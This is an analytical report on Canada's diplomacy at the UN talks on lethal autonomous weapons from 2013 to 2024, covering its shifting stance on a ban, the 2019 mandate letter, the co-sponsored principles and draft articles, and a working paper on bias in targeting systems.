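# Canada's diplomats at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

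## The Geneva talks and Canada's position before December 2019

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and have disagreed throughout about how to define them and whether to prohibit them. Canada has taken part from the beginning. In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his foreign minister to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Canadian diplomats had not been asking for one until then. Their exact position has to be pieced together, because they spent much of the first six years of talks asking others questions.

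### A forum that runs on consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV, which pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995. The treaty's members, the High Contracting Parties, decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. Wareham (2014) points out in *Report on Activities* that any one state could have kept autonomous weapons off the agenda when members took up the subject in November 2013. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Her reports are a detailed source for what delegates said in the early years, though they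 are a campaigner's notes, and she describes her country summaries as thumbnails.

Canada had more experience than most countries with the drawbacks of consensus. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on weak rules for landmines, so Canada started negotiations outside the convention. This "Ottawa Process" produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, cited that history and Norway's similar move on cluster munitions a decade later to show that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had another route if the CCW talks failed.

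The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states to 94. Delegates heard from invited roboticists, lawyers and military specialists, and the chair then wrote a non-binding report in his own name. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every member state, and diplomats do most of the talking.

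The main product of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) by 2019 was a list of Guiding Principles. There were ten in 2018, and the GGE then added an eleventh on human-machine interaction, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) connects with the growing attention to human control. The High Contracting Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted all eleven in November 2019. Among other things, the principles affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, that states should review new weapons for legality, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. The principles are not legally binding and neither support nor oppose a ban.

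International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon, and each state runs this Article 36 review on its own weapons. The talks have been divided from the start over whether such checks are enough. Campaigners think they are not. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty (2019) argued for Human Rights Watch that weapons applying force without meaningful human control would directly challenge IHL. Meaningful human control is the campaigners' standard, under which a person must understand and be able to direct a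 weapon's use of force.

### Who speaks for Canada

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, represents the country through its disarmament officials in Ottawa and the permanent mission in Geneva. They settle Canada's position with the Department of National Defence, which runs the forces that any new rule would bind, and with legal advisers, who must be satisfied with what a delegate says about the law.

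The public record seldom shows who represented Canada at the talks. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views on International Legal Issues* (Lewis, 2020), a Harvard Law School catalogue of government statements, names one Canadian diplomat, Rosemary McCarney. She was the permanent representative in Geneva and addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2019) lists Canada's speaker on international humanitarian law only as "Mr."

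### From "rather speculative" to "premature"

Canada first spoke about lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2013. In February 2014, its armed forces sent representatives to a workshop at the US Naval War College on the legal implications of autonomous weapons. The other military participants came from the United States, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom.

Canada made its first real statement of a position in May 2014. According to Wareham's summary, the delegation found it "rather speculative" to discuss a weapon that "does not really exist yet", but thought the exercise useful. It admitted that Canada had no fully developed position and said that Canada was not developing such systems. It considered existing IHL sufficient for the time being, but said that if discussion revealed a "compelling need to regulate", Canada would "play its part in determining how best to achieve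 this". The delegation also wanted to discuss definitions, the weapons' military potential and limits, and the meaning of meaningful human control. Wareham classed the speech among the "relatively weak statements", together with those of Australia, Russia, Spain and the United States. That seems a fair judgement of how much Canada committed itself to, although the delegation left open the possibility of new rules if others could prove the need for them.

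After that, there is less evidence of Canada's position. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* (2014) lists seventeen states and the European Union as speakers on autonomous weapons, but not Canada. Lewis lists no Canadian statement or paper for 2014 or 2015. That list also omits Canada's May 2014 speech, so it doesn't prove that Canada was silent at the April 2015 meeting, but it suggests that the delegation left little in writing.

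Before the April 2016 meeting, the chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, invited papers, and only five states sent any: Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland. Canada sent two "food for thought" papers, one on mapping autonomy and the other on context and complexity. In the opening exchange, its delegate said Canada "does not believe a ban is the best approach now". During the week, Canadian delegates also joined the debates on definitions, law, human rights and security. They said the interaction between human and machine was what was "unique and potentially problematic" about the weapons. They asked what level of risk would be acceptable, how using such weapons might degrade the operator's dignity, and whether it mattered if a weapon worked in the air, on land or at sea.

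Canada's diplomats were most revealing when they discussed the law, calling the legal review of new weapons "extremely important" and supporting a "compliance-based approach" that Switzerland had proposed. Switzerland focused on tasks rather than control, asking which tasks governed by international humanitarian law, especially in choosing and attacking targets, a machine would take over from a person in whole or in part. It thought it was too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. This approach could appeal to a government without a settled policy, which could take the law seriously and still leave the question of a ban open.

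Other delegations saw problems with relying on reviews. China complained of "deficiencies" in what it called "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". India observed that some states do not conduct reviews at all, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon. Norway raised a more basic objection, that many core rules of IHL presume that a human being is exercising judgment. If that is right, a weapon that leaves no room for human judgment would fail to comply with those rules however much the engineering improved. This is close to the campaigners' case for a ban.

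Canada's position changed little over the next two years. In 2017 it told the General Assembly that states needed a "deeper understanding" of these weapons within the CCW. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that in May 2018 the government called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist". Shapiro also writes that the government had announced no position on a ban before December 2019. That is true of formal policy, but Canadian officials had by then twice described a ban as the wrong step for the moment.

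The reason Canada's diplomats gave in 2018 was weak. Egypt's delegate had asked in 2016 why it was difficult to ban the weapons before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet, and the blinding-laser protocol shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance. The United Kingdom had a better argument, that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". Meanwhile, the Campaign's count of governments in favour of a ban rose from 14 in April 2016 to 29 in October 2019. Most of Canada's closest military partners were not among them. Shapiro lists Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents, along with Russia.

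### Observer or participant?

Lewis lists Canadian statements at the talks for every year from 2016 to 2019, including an opening statement to the Group of Governmental Experts in April 2018, two statements in March 2019 (on international humanitarian law and on the human element in the use of force) and a spoken intervention that August. In April 2016 the delegation did more than most of the 94 states present. *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute that favours a ban, says Canada had been "more an observer than a participant" since 2014, which is unfair as a description of how often Canada spoke.

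The charge holds up better if it concerns initiative. Lewis lists no Canadian working paper after 2016. Argentina wrote one on strengthening weapons reviews in 2018 and a questionnaire on the same subject in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records that the United States presented a paper on applying IHL to autonomy in weapons. Canada wanted the talks to concentrate on these same subjects. Canada also did not join the states pushing hardest for new law. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol, as opposed to a political declaration). Canada participated regularly, but after 2016 it made very few proposals of its own.

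### Pressure at home

Before the 2015 election that brought them to power, the Liberals told campaigners that autonomous weapons posed "new and serious ethical questions". They promised to work with experts and civil society so that the government would develop "appropriate policies" on the weapons' use and proliferation, but they did not promise a ban. Mines Action Canada, a founding member of the Campaign, included this answer in its post *2016: A year for action* (2016) and was already pressing the new government for a national policy.

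Canada's 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, included one sentence on the subject, committing the armed forces to keeping "appropriate human involvement" whenever they use capabilities that can apply lethal force. At the April 2016 meeting in Geneva, many states had spoken of meaningful human control, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The agreed recommendations used "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise, which Biontino called a rapprochement, though Wareham called the phrase awkward. Whether or not the defence policy's drafters took the phrase from there, it suited a government that had not chosen between the two positions. Canadian delegates often repeated the policy's sentence at the UN, according to Project Ploughshares, which commented that the meaning of "appropriate" was "anybody's guess".

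On 2 November 2017, days before the GGE's first session, more than 200 Canadian artificial intelligence researchers and experts wrote to Trudeau, urging him to take "a strong and leading position" against autonomous weapons internationally and asking for national legislation against them. The letter was awkward for the government because, as OpenCanada's *Why 'killer robots' are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019) points out, some of its co-writers led the three research centres central to Ottawa's own $125 million artificial intelligence strategy.

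In a written question of 1 June 2018, a member of Parliament asked when the prime minister would respond to the letter (openparliament.ca, 2018). The member also asked whether the government was working on a policy that went beyond the "single sentence" in the defence document, and what it was doing to keep Canadian artificial intelligence out of autonomous weapons at home and abroad.

In January 2019 the Campaign released a poll that the research company Ipsos had conducted in 26 countries the month before. About 60% of Canadian respondents opposed autonomous weapons, close to the 61% across all the countries surveyed, while 15% supported their use and 25% were unsure. Canadian opposition had been 55% in a near-identical survey two years earlier. Of the Canadians opposed, 67% gave as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. An OpenCanada article on the poll described the government's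 own position as "nowhere special". Some caution is in order, because the Campaign paid for the poll and an employee of Mines Action Canada wrote the article.

### The statement of November 2019

Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019), a four-page statement to the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties on 13–15 November, shows little of this pressure. Canada recognised the CCW as "the appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS and supported two more years of work by the GGE, in 2020 and 2021. It said the legal debate "should centre on compliance with International Humanitarian Law", including every state's duty to make sure that its weapons are lawful. The delegation called the endorsement of the Guiding Principles "a very positive achievement", asked members to find common ground on two points still in brackets in the GGE's report, and hoped that discussions would keep pace with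 technology. The statement gave about as much space to the Convention's unpaid bills as to autonomous weapons.

Canada neither called for a ban on autonomous weapons nor argued against one. It came closest to the subject in a passage on the bombing and shelling of populated areas. The delegation treated indiscriminate use as a matter of compliance with the law, "as opposed to a problem inherent to a type of weapon", and added that the CCW's past successes had "relied on narrowly defining the weapons to be considered for prohibition". Canada applied this reasoning only to explosive weapons, but it is consistent with the compliance-based approach the delegation had favoured for autonomous weapons since 2016. The case for banning autonomous weapons rests on the opposite premise, that the problem is inherent to the type of weapon.

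The choice of forum also mattered, because any opponent of the ban could block it in the CCW. Canada had once taken the landmine issue to another forum, but it was now endorsing the CCW without mentioning an alternative. Trudeau's mandate letter to the foreign minister came out a month later.

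## The 2019 instruction to seek a ban, and what officials did with it

On 13 December 2019, four weeks after Canada's delegation in Geneva had avoided the subject of a ban, Justin Trudeau published a list of tasks for his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne. In the *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2019), he instructed Champagne to "advance international efforts to ban" fully autonomous weapons, so that states would neither develop nor use them. The instruction was the fifth of six items under a heading on democracy, human rights, international law and press freedom. Trudeau named no forum or deadline for the ban.

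A mandate letter is a political instruction without legal force. It matters because the prime minister can dismiss a minister who neglects it, and because anyone can compare the published list with the results. It affects civil servants indirectly. Champagne had to deliver his priorities through "established legislative, regulatory and Cabinet processes", and his deputy minister, the department's most senior official, had to brief him on the decisions this would require. Officials therefore had to turn one line of the letter into a policy that the rest of the government, including the Department of National Defence, could accept.

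### An election promise

The line came from the Liberal Party's platform for the October 2019 election, *A Real Plan for the Middle Class*. The party promised to take a "leadership role" on the ethics of new technology by "developing and supporting international protocols to ban" fully autonomous weapons. This was one of a list of five foreign policy commitments, four of which reappear in Champagne's letter, so the ban probably reached him as part of that list. Canada's diplomats do not seem to have asked for it. They did not mention the promise when they addressed the CCW in November 2019, after the party had won the election.

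The wording became weaker between the platform and the letter. A government can advance "international efforts" just by helping with someone else's, without drafting the binding rules that developing a protocol requires.

Campaigners still expected a lot from the instruction. Mines Action Canada called it "pretty big news" and thought a ban was possible within two or three years if Canada joined Austria, Brazil and Chile in working for one. It said it would watch whether Champagne drew up a strategy with his colleagues in defence, innovation, public safety and justice. Project Ploughshares also welcomed the instruction, but predicted resistance from National Defence, which "might feel constrained" by a prohibition on new technologies.

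### Inside the department

Officials took up the instruction. Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020) is a memorandum to the minister from the department's international security and political affairs branch, dated 12 February 2020. The rest of its title repeats the line from the mandate letter. Only its entry in the government's register of briefing notes is public. The entry marks the memorandum "For Information", so officials were not using it to ask Champagne for a decision. They may have described a plan already under way, or explained why the task was difficult. Either way, within two months the instruction had reached the officials who would have to act on it.

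Nine days later Champagne gave a speech in Montreal on Canada's foreign policy priorities. He did not mention autonomous weapons or any other disarmament issue, according to *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), an article in Project Ploughshares' magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor. The article acknowledged that this did not prove a lack of intent, and raised the possibility that the government's position was "still in flux".

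In June Global Affairs Canada prepared a briefing book, *Minister of Foreign Affairs appearance before the Committee of the Whole* (2020), for Champagne's questioning by the House of Commons. It covers 29 topics, including a chemical weapons bill and the security of 5G networks, but not autonomous weapons. The department had plenty of other work, and the book deals with the pandemic, the two Canadians China had detained, the airliner Iran had shot down in January and the election for a UN Security Council seat, held on the day of the hearing. Such a book prepares a minister for likely questions, so the omission suggests that officials did not expect members of Parliament to ask about the ban. Work on it may have continued out of public view, but six months after the instruction there was little political pressure to show results.

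### The line in later mandate letters

Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) gave him six further priorities, beginning with relations with the United States and the global response to COVID-19. The ban was not among them, but the 2019 instruction remained in force because Trudeau also wrote that "nothing in this letter replaces any previous commitments or expectations" and reminded Garneau that he was responsible for the 2019 commitments.

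The instruction lapsed with the next minister. The letter that the Office of the Prime Minister (2021) published for Mélanie Joly on 16 December 2021 does not mention autonomous weapons and has no clause carrying over the tasks from 2019. It does include two other promises from the same part of the 2019 platform, a Canadian centre to support democracy abroad and the use of sanctions against human rights abusers. The omission did not reverse the policy, since mandate letters do not list every file a minister works on, as Librarianship.ca's *Highlights from the 2021 Ministerial Mandate Letters* (2021) points out. Joly could still have worked for a ban without an instruction from Trudeau.

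Mark Carney, who became prime minister in 2025, replaced the separate letters with a single *Mandate Letter* to the whole cabinet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In it, he asked ministers to work out how they could contribute to a set of shared missions. Policy Options (2025) contrasted this with Trudeau's tendency to copy platform commitments directly into government policy. The foreign minister had been given the instruction to seek a ban in that way, and Carney's letter has no list of tasks for the foreign minister in which it could reappear.

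### What Canada meant by "fully autonomous"

Officials explained their understanding of the commitment in the Government of Canada's *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles*, which goes through the eleven principles of 2019 one at a time. The paper is undated, but it repeats the mandate letter's commitment almost word for word, so it must be later than December 2019, and ceasefire.ca has a copy in a folder for July 2022. It was probably written in 2020 or 2021, while the instruction was in force. The UN's own copy would settle the date, but it is not easy to find. The date affects how much credit officials deserve, because if the paper is from 2020, they put the commitment in writing during the year when critics accused them of doing nothing.

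Canada begins by separating two terms that many people use interchangeably. It says fully autonomous weapons systems, which might be lethal or non-lethal, "would leave no room for appropriate human involvement", while lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "would be less than fully autonomous". This distinction is unusual because in the Geneva talks, LAWS are generally the weapons that campaigners want to prohibit. Canada instead applies the ban to fully autonomous systems.

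The Commentary is broader in one respect than Canada's 2017 defence policy, whose sentence on human involvement covered only lethal force. The Commentary drops the word "lethal", so a machine that injured or disabled people without any human involvement would also be unacceptable.

Canada's case for the ban is mainly legal. It believes that armed forces could not use fully autonomous weapons in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), and therefore commits itself to efforts to ban their development and use. It adds that such weapons would make it difficult to trace responsibility for decisions. Before 2019, according to The Ploughshares Monitor, Canada had used much the same legal premise to argue against new rules, reasoning that a ban was unnecessary if the law already forbade weapons that made their own decisions.

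A treaty banning a weapon that is already unlawful can still be useful, because it can stop states from developing the weapon and free them from relying on each other's secret legal reviews. But this ban would restrict Canada very little. If a fully autonomous weapon is by definition one that leaves no room for appropriate human involvement, and Canada thinks the law requires such involvement, the ban would not take away any weapon Canada believes it could lawfully use.

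The commitment to ban development is also hard to reconcile with Canada's written position on research. Canada wants states to remain free to study autonomy and "what autonomous systems can be appropriately tasked to do", for military as well as civilian purposes. A treaty banning development would have to distinguish it from permitted research, and Canada does not suggest how.

At the end of the paper, Canada calls the CCW the right forum because its members include the major military powers, and then says that "further discussion within the CCW is required before calling for a particular outcome". This statement is a bigger problem because Canada committed itself to a particular outcome, a ban, a few pages earlier.

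Given the distinction between the two kinds of weapon, Canada may want both a ban on fully autonomous weapons and more discussion of LAWS. But the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) exists to discuss LAWS. If LAWS are less than fully autonomous, the weapons Canada wants to ban fall outside the group's subject, and Canada proposes no other forum for negotiating about them.

### A munition that finds its own target

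Much depends on the definition. For example, an operator might launch a munition that circles over ten square kilometres for thirty minutes and strikes whatever matches the radar signature of an air-defence battery, without anyone confirming the target first. Canada does not discuss such a weapon in the Commentary, so the following analysis interprets the document's wording and does not state Canadian policy.

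On one reading, the ban does not cover this munition. Canada says people can exercise the judgment that makes up appropriate involvement at many stages, from research and procurement through testing, legal review and training to target selection and weapons release. People have acted at all of these stages. Engineers have tested the munition, and lawyers have reviewed it. A commander has chosen the area, time limit and target profile, and in that sense has selected the target. The operator has released the weapon by launching it. It would therefore be odd to say that it leaves "no room" for human involvement. The munition would count as a LAWS, but Canada could use it if it passed the legal review.

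On another reading, the ban applies because the munition selects both the particular radar and the moment to strike it after launch. The Commentary supports this reading too. Canada objects to fully autonomous weapons for "removing human involvement from part of their life cycle", which implies that careful work at other stages cannot make up for the lack of human involvement at one. If a person must choose the individual target, the munition is fully autonomous and Canada is committed to banning it.

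Canada presents its list of stages only as an example, and does not say which are indispensable or how much judgment is enough at any one of them. If the search lasted three days, or the target profile matched any truck, the operator would know much less at launch about what the weapon would hit. Even in the thirty-minute version, a civilian bus could stop beside the battery after the operator could no longer intervene. Canada does say that people deploying a weapon should consider the surroundings, the target and the weapon's predicted performance. That would count against the three-day search, but a commander still wouldn't know where the limit is.

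Canada's allies had definitions that would have settled whether the munition counted as autonomous. Shapiro, in the Library of Parliament briefing of December 2019, quotes the United States as defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The munition meets that definition. It does not meet the British defence ministry's definition of "fully autonomous", which requires "the ability to understand higher-level intent", because it only matches radar signals. A ban using the American definition would cover weapons that armies could build with existing technology, while one using the British definition would cover only machines that nobody has made.

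Supporters of the ban were not entirely clear about this either. In its response to the mandate letter, Project Ploughshares described the proposed ban as covering only weapons "that function without any human control", which seems to exempt the munition. But in the same article it wanted Canada to insist on human decisions in selecting and engaging targets, which seems to prohibit the weapon.

### Canada at the meetings of 2020 and 2021

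The first GGE session after the mandate letter took place in September 2020, with delegates taking part online. Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons* reports that "Canada remained silent" for the whole week. Germany organised virtual events that year on autonomous weapons in April and on new technologies and arms control in November, and by the same account Canada made no meaningful contribution to either. Project Ploughshares contrasts this with Canada's effort in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body for responsible AI that Canada had founded with France and whose council it was chairing.

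The pandemic partly excuses this. It disrupted the diplomatic calendar, and Global Affairs Canada had emergencies to deal with. Project Ploughshares concedes that 2020 was a difficult year. But the pandemic explains a lack of new proposals better than it explains silence in a meeting that delegates could join from home.

Canada was more active in 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists Canadian speakers on at least eight days of that year's three sessions, from the discussion of international humanitarian law on 3 August to the last day of talks on 8 December. Canada still spoke much less than the leading participants. On 2 December, for example, its delegate spoke once and the American delegation four times. Canada also did not join the 4 August statement on the human role in the use of force by Austria, Brazil and Chile, which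 had proposed a treaty in 2018, and four other countries.

The speaker lists do not show whether a Canadian delegate ever asked for a ban, because they give only the speakers. The recordings are in the UN's Geneva archive. The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) describes Canada's contributions over several years as "a few vague statements" on IHL and human responsibility, with little response to what other delegations said. The article concludes that the 2019 mandate "was never implemented". By then Canada had joined the United States and four other allies in proposing a set of principles, in March 2022.

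That verdict is too sweeping if it covers everything officials did, since they briefed the minister and wrote the commitment into a national position. It is much harder to dispute as a judgement of their diplomacy, because advancing an international effort means trying to move other governments, and there is no public sign that Canada tried to in these two years. The Ploughshares Monitor suggests that National Defence wanted to keep its options open and that Canada was reluctant to diverge from the United States. Both explanations are plausible, but the magazine infers them without citing any internal document.

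Canada's own explanation, given in the Commentary, is that agreement has to include the major military powers and therefore requires more common understanding first. This has some merit, because a ban that the United States, Russia and China ignored would leave out many of the armed forces most likely to use the weapons, and a country that has not declared for either side may find it easier to mediate. Martin, in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, calls Canada's ambiguity "understandable", though he wants Canada to give it up and support a binding treaty. But the consensus rule governs what the CCW can adopt and doesn't restrict what a delegation may ask for. About 30 governments had publicly supported a ban by 2020, and Canada could have joined them without anyone's consent.

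## Canada's proposals, vote and written views, 2022 to 2024

Canada began to sign proposals in 2022. Over the next two years it co-sponsored two texts on regulating autonomous weapons and one on bias, voted for a General Assembly resolution, and sent the UN Secretary-General its written views. None of these documents is legally binding, but they show which rules Canada was ready to ask other states to accept and why it would not ask for a treaty.

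### The principles of March 2022

The March 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) opened with two days of argument over procedure because Russia objected that restrictions on air travel put its diplomats at a disadvantage. That month Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022).

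Under the principles, states must not use an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, that is inherently indiscriminate, or that is otherwise incapable of lawful use. Nobody may design an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would "invariably be excessive", or to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. Developers must also make sure that users can anticipate and control the weapon's effects as far as the law requires.

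These prohibitions are narrow. Because of the word "invariably", for example, a weapon could cause excessive civilian harm in nine attacks out of ten and still pass that part of the test, even though each of those nine attacks might be unlawful under the ordinary rules.

The rule about responsibility comes closest to a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but a person can be responsible for an attack without being involved in it. A commander who releases a machine over a city and takes no further part is still responsible for what it does. Canada wrote in 2024 that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, "be it by a human subordinate or a machine". If so, it is hard to think of a weapon that the rule would exclude. Canada also argues that full autonomy makes responsibility hard to trace. The rule may be meant to address that problem, but the sponsors did not explain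 it that way.

For all other autonomous weapons, the sponsors listed good practices, including testing in realistic conditions, controls that operators can readily understand, training in the limits of the system's autonomy, and reporting of incidents that may have broken the law. States "can" also limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. The parties would only "intend" to implement these measures "as appropriate" in their national systems.

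The sponsors thought the principles especially relevant when an operator relies on the machine to select targets and has not identified a specific target before activating it. One example is the circling munition discussed earlier, which strikes whatever matches an air-defence radar. The principles would allow it if the commander could anticipate and control its effects well enough. Canada's Commentary on the Guiding Principles had left open whether such a weapon was "fully autonomous" and should therefore be banned. The 2022 text does not address this, since it neither mentions fully autonomous weapons nor requires "appropriate human involvement".

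### The paper Canada did not sign

Argentina and 22 other states (2022) submitted a competing paper to the same group. Like the six states, they started from the premise that weapons incapable of lawful use are "de facto already prohibited", and they proposed many of the same limits, such as those on targets, duration and area. But the six offered these limits as options for each government to consider, while the 23 wanted states to agree on them together. The 23 accepted that voluntary measures could build confidence, but not that they could replace international rules.

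The 23 also went further in substance. They wanted to prohibit weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to require human control that allows an operator to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon. They also argued that selecting and engaging targets without any human control raises questions of human dignity, an ethical objection that better engineering would not answer. Still, theirs was also only a working paper, and in it they called for "rules and limits" without specifying a treaty.

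The Ploughshares Monitor found it "perhaps disheartening" that Canada had chosen the six-state text, and said the phrase "good practices" treated the weapons' development and use as "a done deal". The objection to the phrase is a little unfair, since states could adopt good practices for some weapons and ban others. The criticism of Canada's choice is stronger, because Canada could have signed the other paper without leaving the Western camp. Belgium and Luxembourg, both NATO members, had signed it, as had Switzerland, whose "compliance-based approach" Canada had supported in 2016.

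Canada did little to promote the text it had chosen, at least at first. According to the Monitor, Canada did not speak at the virtual sessions that Brazil held as GGE chair on 26 and 27 April, although the United States and South Korea did.

### Draft articles that create no obligation

In March 2023 the same six states turned much of this material into a set of seven articles, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists Poland as another sponsor of the next revision. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by the time the group resubmitted the articles in 2024. Canada sponsored the articles each time.

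Under Article 7, the articles "seek to clarify" existing international humanitarian law (IHL). Although they look like a treaty, they neither create a legal obligation nor permit any departure from one. The central idea, in Article 1, is that the law already prohibits using any weapon that is incapable of lawful use. This prohibition covers autonomous weapons like any others, and states should make sure that nobody designs or develops one that would break it.

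A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully would rule out no additional weapons unless it also specified which ones it covered. The sponsors say their draft articles supply that detail. In its own submission to the Secretary-General, the United States argued that states should spell out how IHL applies to these weapons and how armed forces can effectively implement it, and cited the draft articles as a proposal for doing so.

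The articles contain more guidance than the bare rule. If a commander wants to send the circling munition over ten square kilometres for thirty minutes, Article 3 requires that the commander intend to strike military objectives and that the munition be reliable enough to direct force against them. Under Article 4 the commander should consider how many civilians and real targets will be in the area then, how well the munition tells them apart, and what happens to people nearby when it strikes. Article 5 suggests changing the time or place, giving warnings, or monitoring the weapon in flight. It also provides that commanders "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon where using it would reduce the danger to civilians.

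A commander who worked through that list would make a better decision, but the articles don't specify what that decision should be. If tests showed that the munition mistook a civilian radar for a military one in two cases out of a hundred, one commander could call that "adequate reliability" and another could refuse to launch, and both could cite Article 3. Under Article 2, the urgency of the situation can affect whether it is lawful to rely on the machine, which gives the first commander another argument.

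The wider group of experts reached a similar point in May 2023, when it agreed on non-binding prohibitions and limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, responded in its *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) that these could be a basis for new rules but that "more specific and practical regulations" were necessary.

### A vote in New York and a declaration from Washington

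On 22 December 2023 Canada voted for General Assembly resolution 78/241, the Assembly's first on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the weapons and write a report, but it didn't prohibit or regulate anything. Canada counted 163 other states in support, which matches the November vote in the Assembly's First Committee, but 152 states were in favour in the final vote.

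Canada supported the resolution but wanted to address the weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will reported that Canada was among the delegations that took this position at the November 2023 meeting in Geneva. Canada later welcomed the resolution for describing the GGE as the "central and unique forum" and for reinforcing a two-track approach, in which states prohibit some weapons and regulate others. Its main complaint was that the resolution could have included more on algorithmic bias.

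In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called for negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). In his 2024 report, Guterres again urged states to conclude one by 2026, a recommendation Canada did not share.

Outside the UN, Canada endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is a set of non-binding commitments on matters such as legal review, testing, training and oversight. It covers military AI in general and does not ban any weapon. In keeping with its emphasis on human responsibility, Canada took a leading role in the declaration's working group on accountability. The group seems to have left little public record, and it is unclear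 what it produced or whether it still meets.

### Bias in a target profile

Canada's next proposal was *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, a working paper of March 2024. Reaching Critical Will lists Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama as sponsors. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, add Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, while Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, counts ten sponsors, so others probably joined after the first version. Of the nine named states, only Canada had sponsored the draft articles, but seven of the other eight had signed the 23-state paper in 2022.

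The sponsors cited growing documentation of "gender and racial biases in AI" and argued that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. In a weapon, this could happen through the target profile, the description of what the weapon should target. A profile for an air-defence radar can rely on a physical signal, but no sensor can detect whether a person is a combatant, so a developer has to use substitutes. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn that using age, gender or race as a substitute can lead to bias.

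A model can be biased even when its training data are accurate. If an armed force has watched one community more closely than others, it will have found more targets there, and a model trained on its records can learn to associate that community with danger. Removing the sensitive labels may not help, because the model can find the same pattern in other details. A system trained in the countryside may also misread behaviour in a city, or fail to recognise someone in a wheelchair if its training data included no wheelchair users.

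Much of the evidence for such errors comes from civilian life. Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, cites a study of three facial recognition programs, the worst of which failed on dark-skinned women's faces about a third of the time. Developers can rebalance their data and test and audit more, but Bode points out that systems later found to be biased had worked well in tests. She also describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which weakens the assumption that a human supervisor will catch the mistake.

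Canada had accepted some measures against bias before. The 2022 principles and the 2023 articles both include reducing operators' automation bias and "unintended bias" in the software. The word "unintended" reflects a disagreement. In one technical sense, any system that favours certain features is biased, so a weapon designed to look for tanks is biased on purpose. In its 2024 views, however, Canada expressed concern about "unintended or intended biases", which would also cover a state that deliberately programmed a weapon to treat all men of fighting age as targets.

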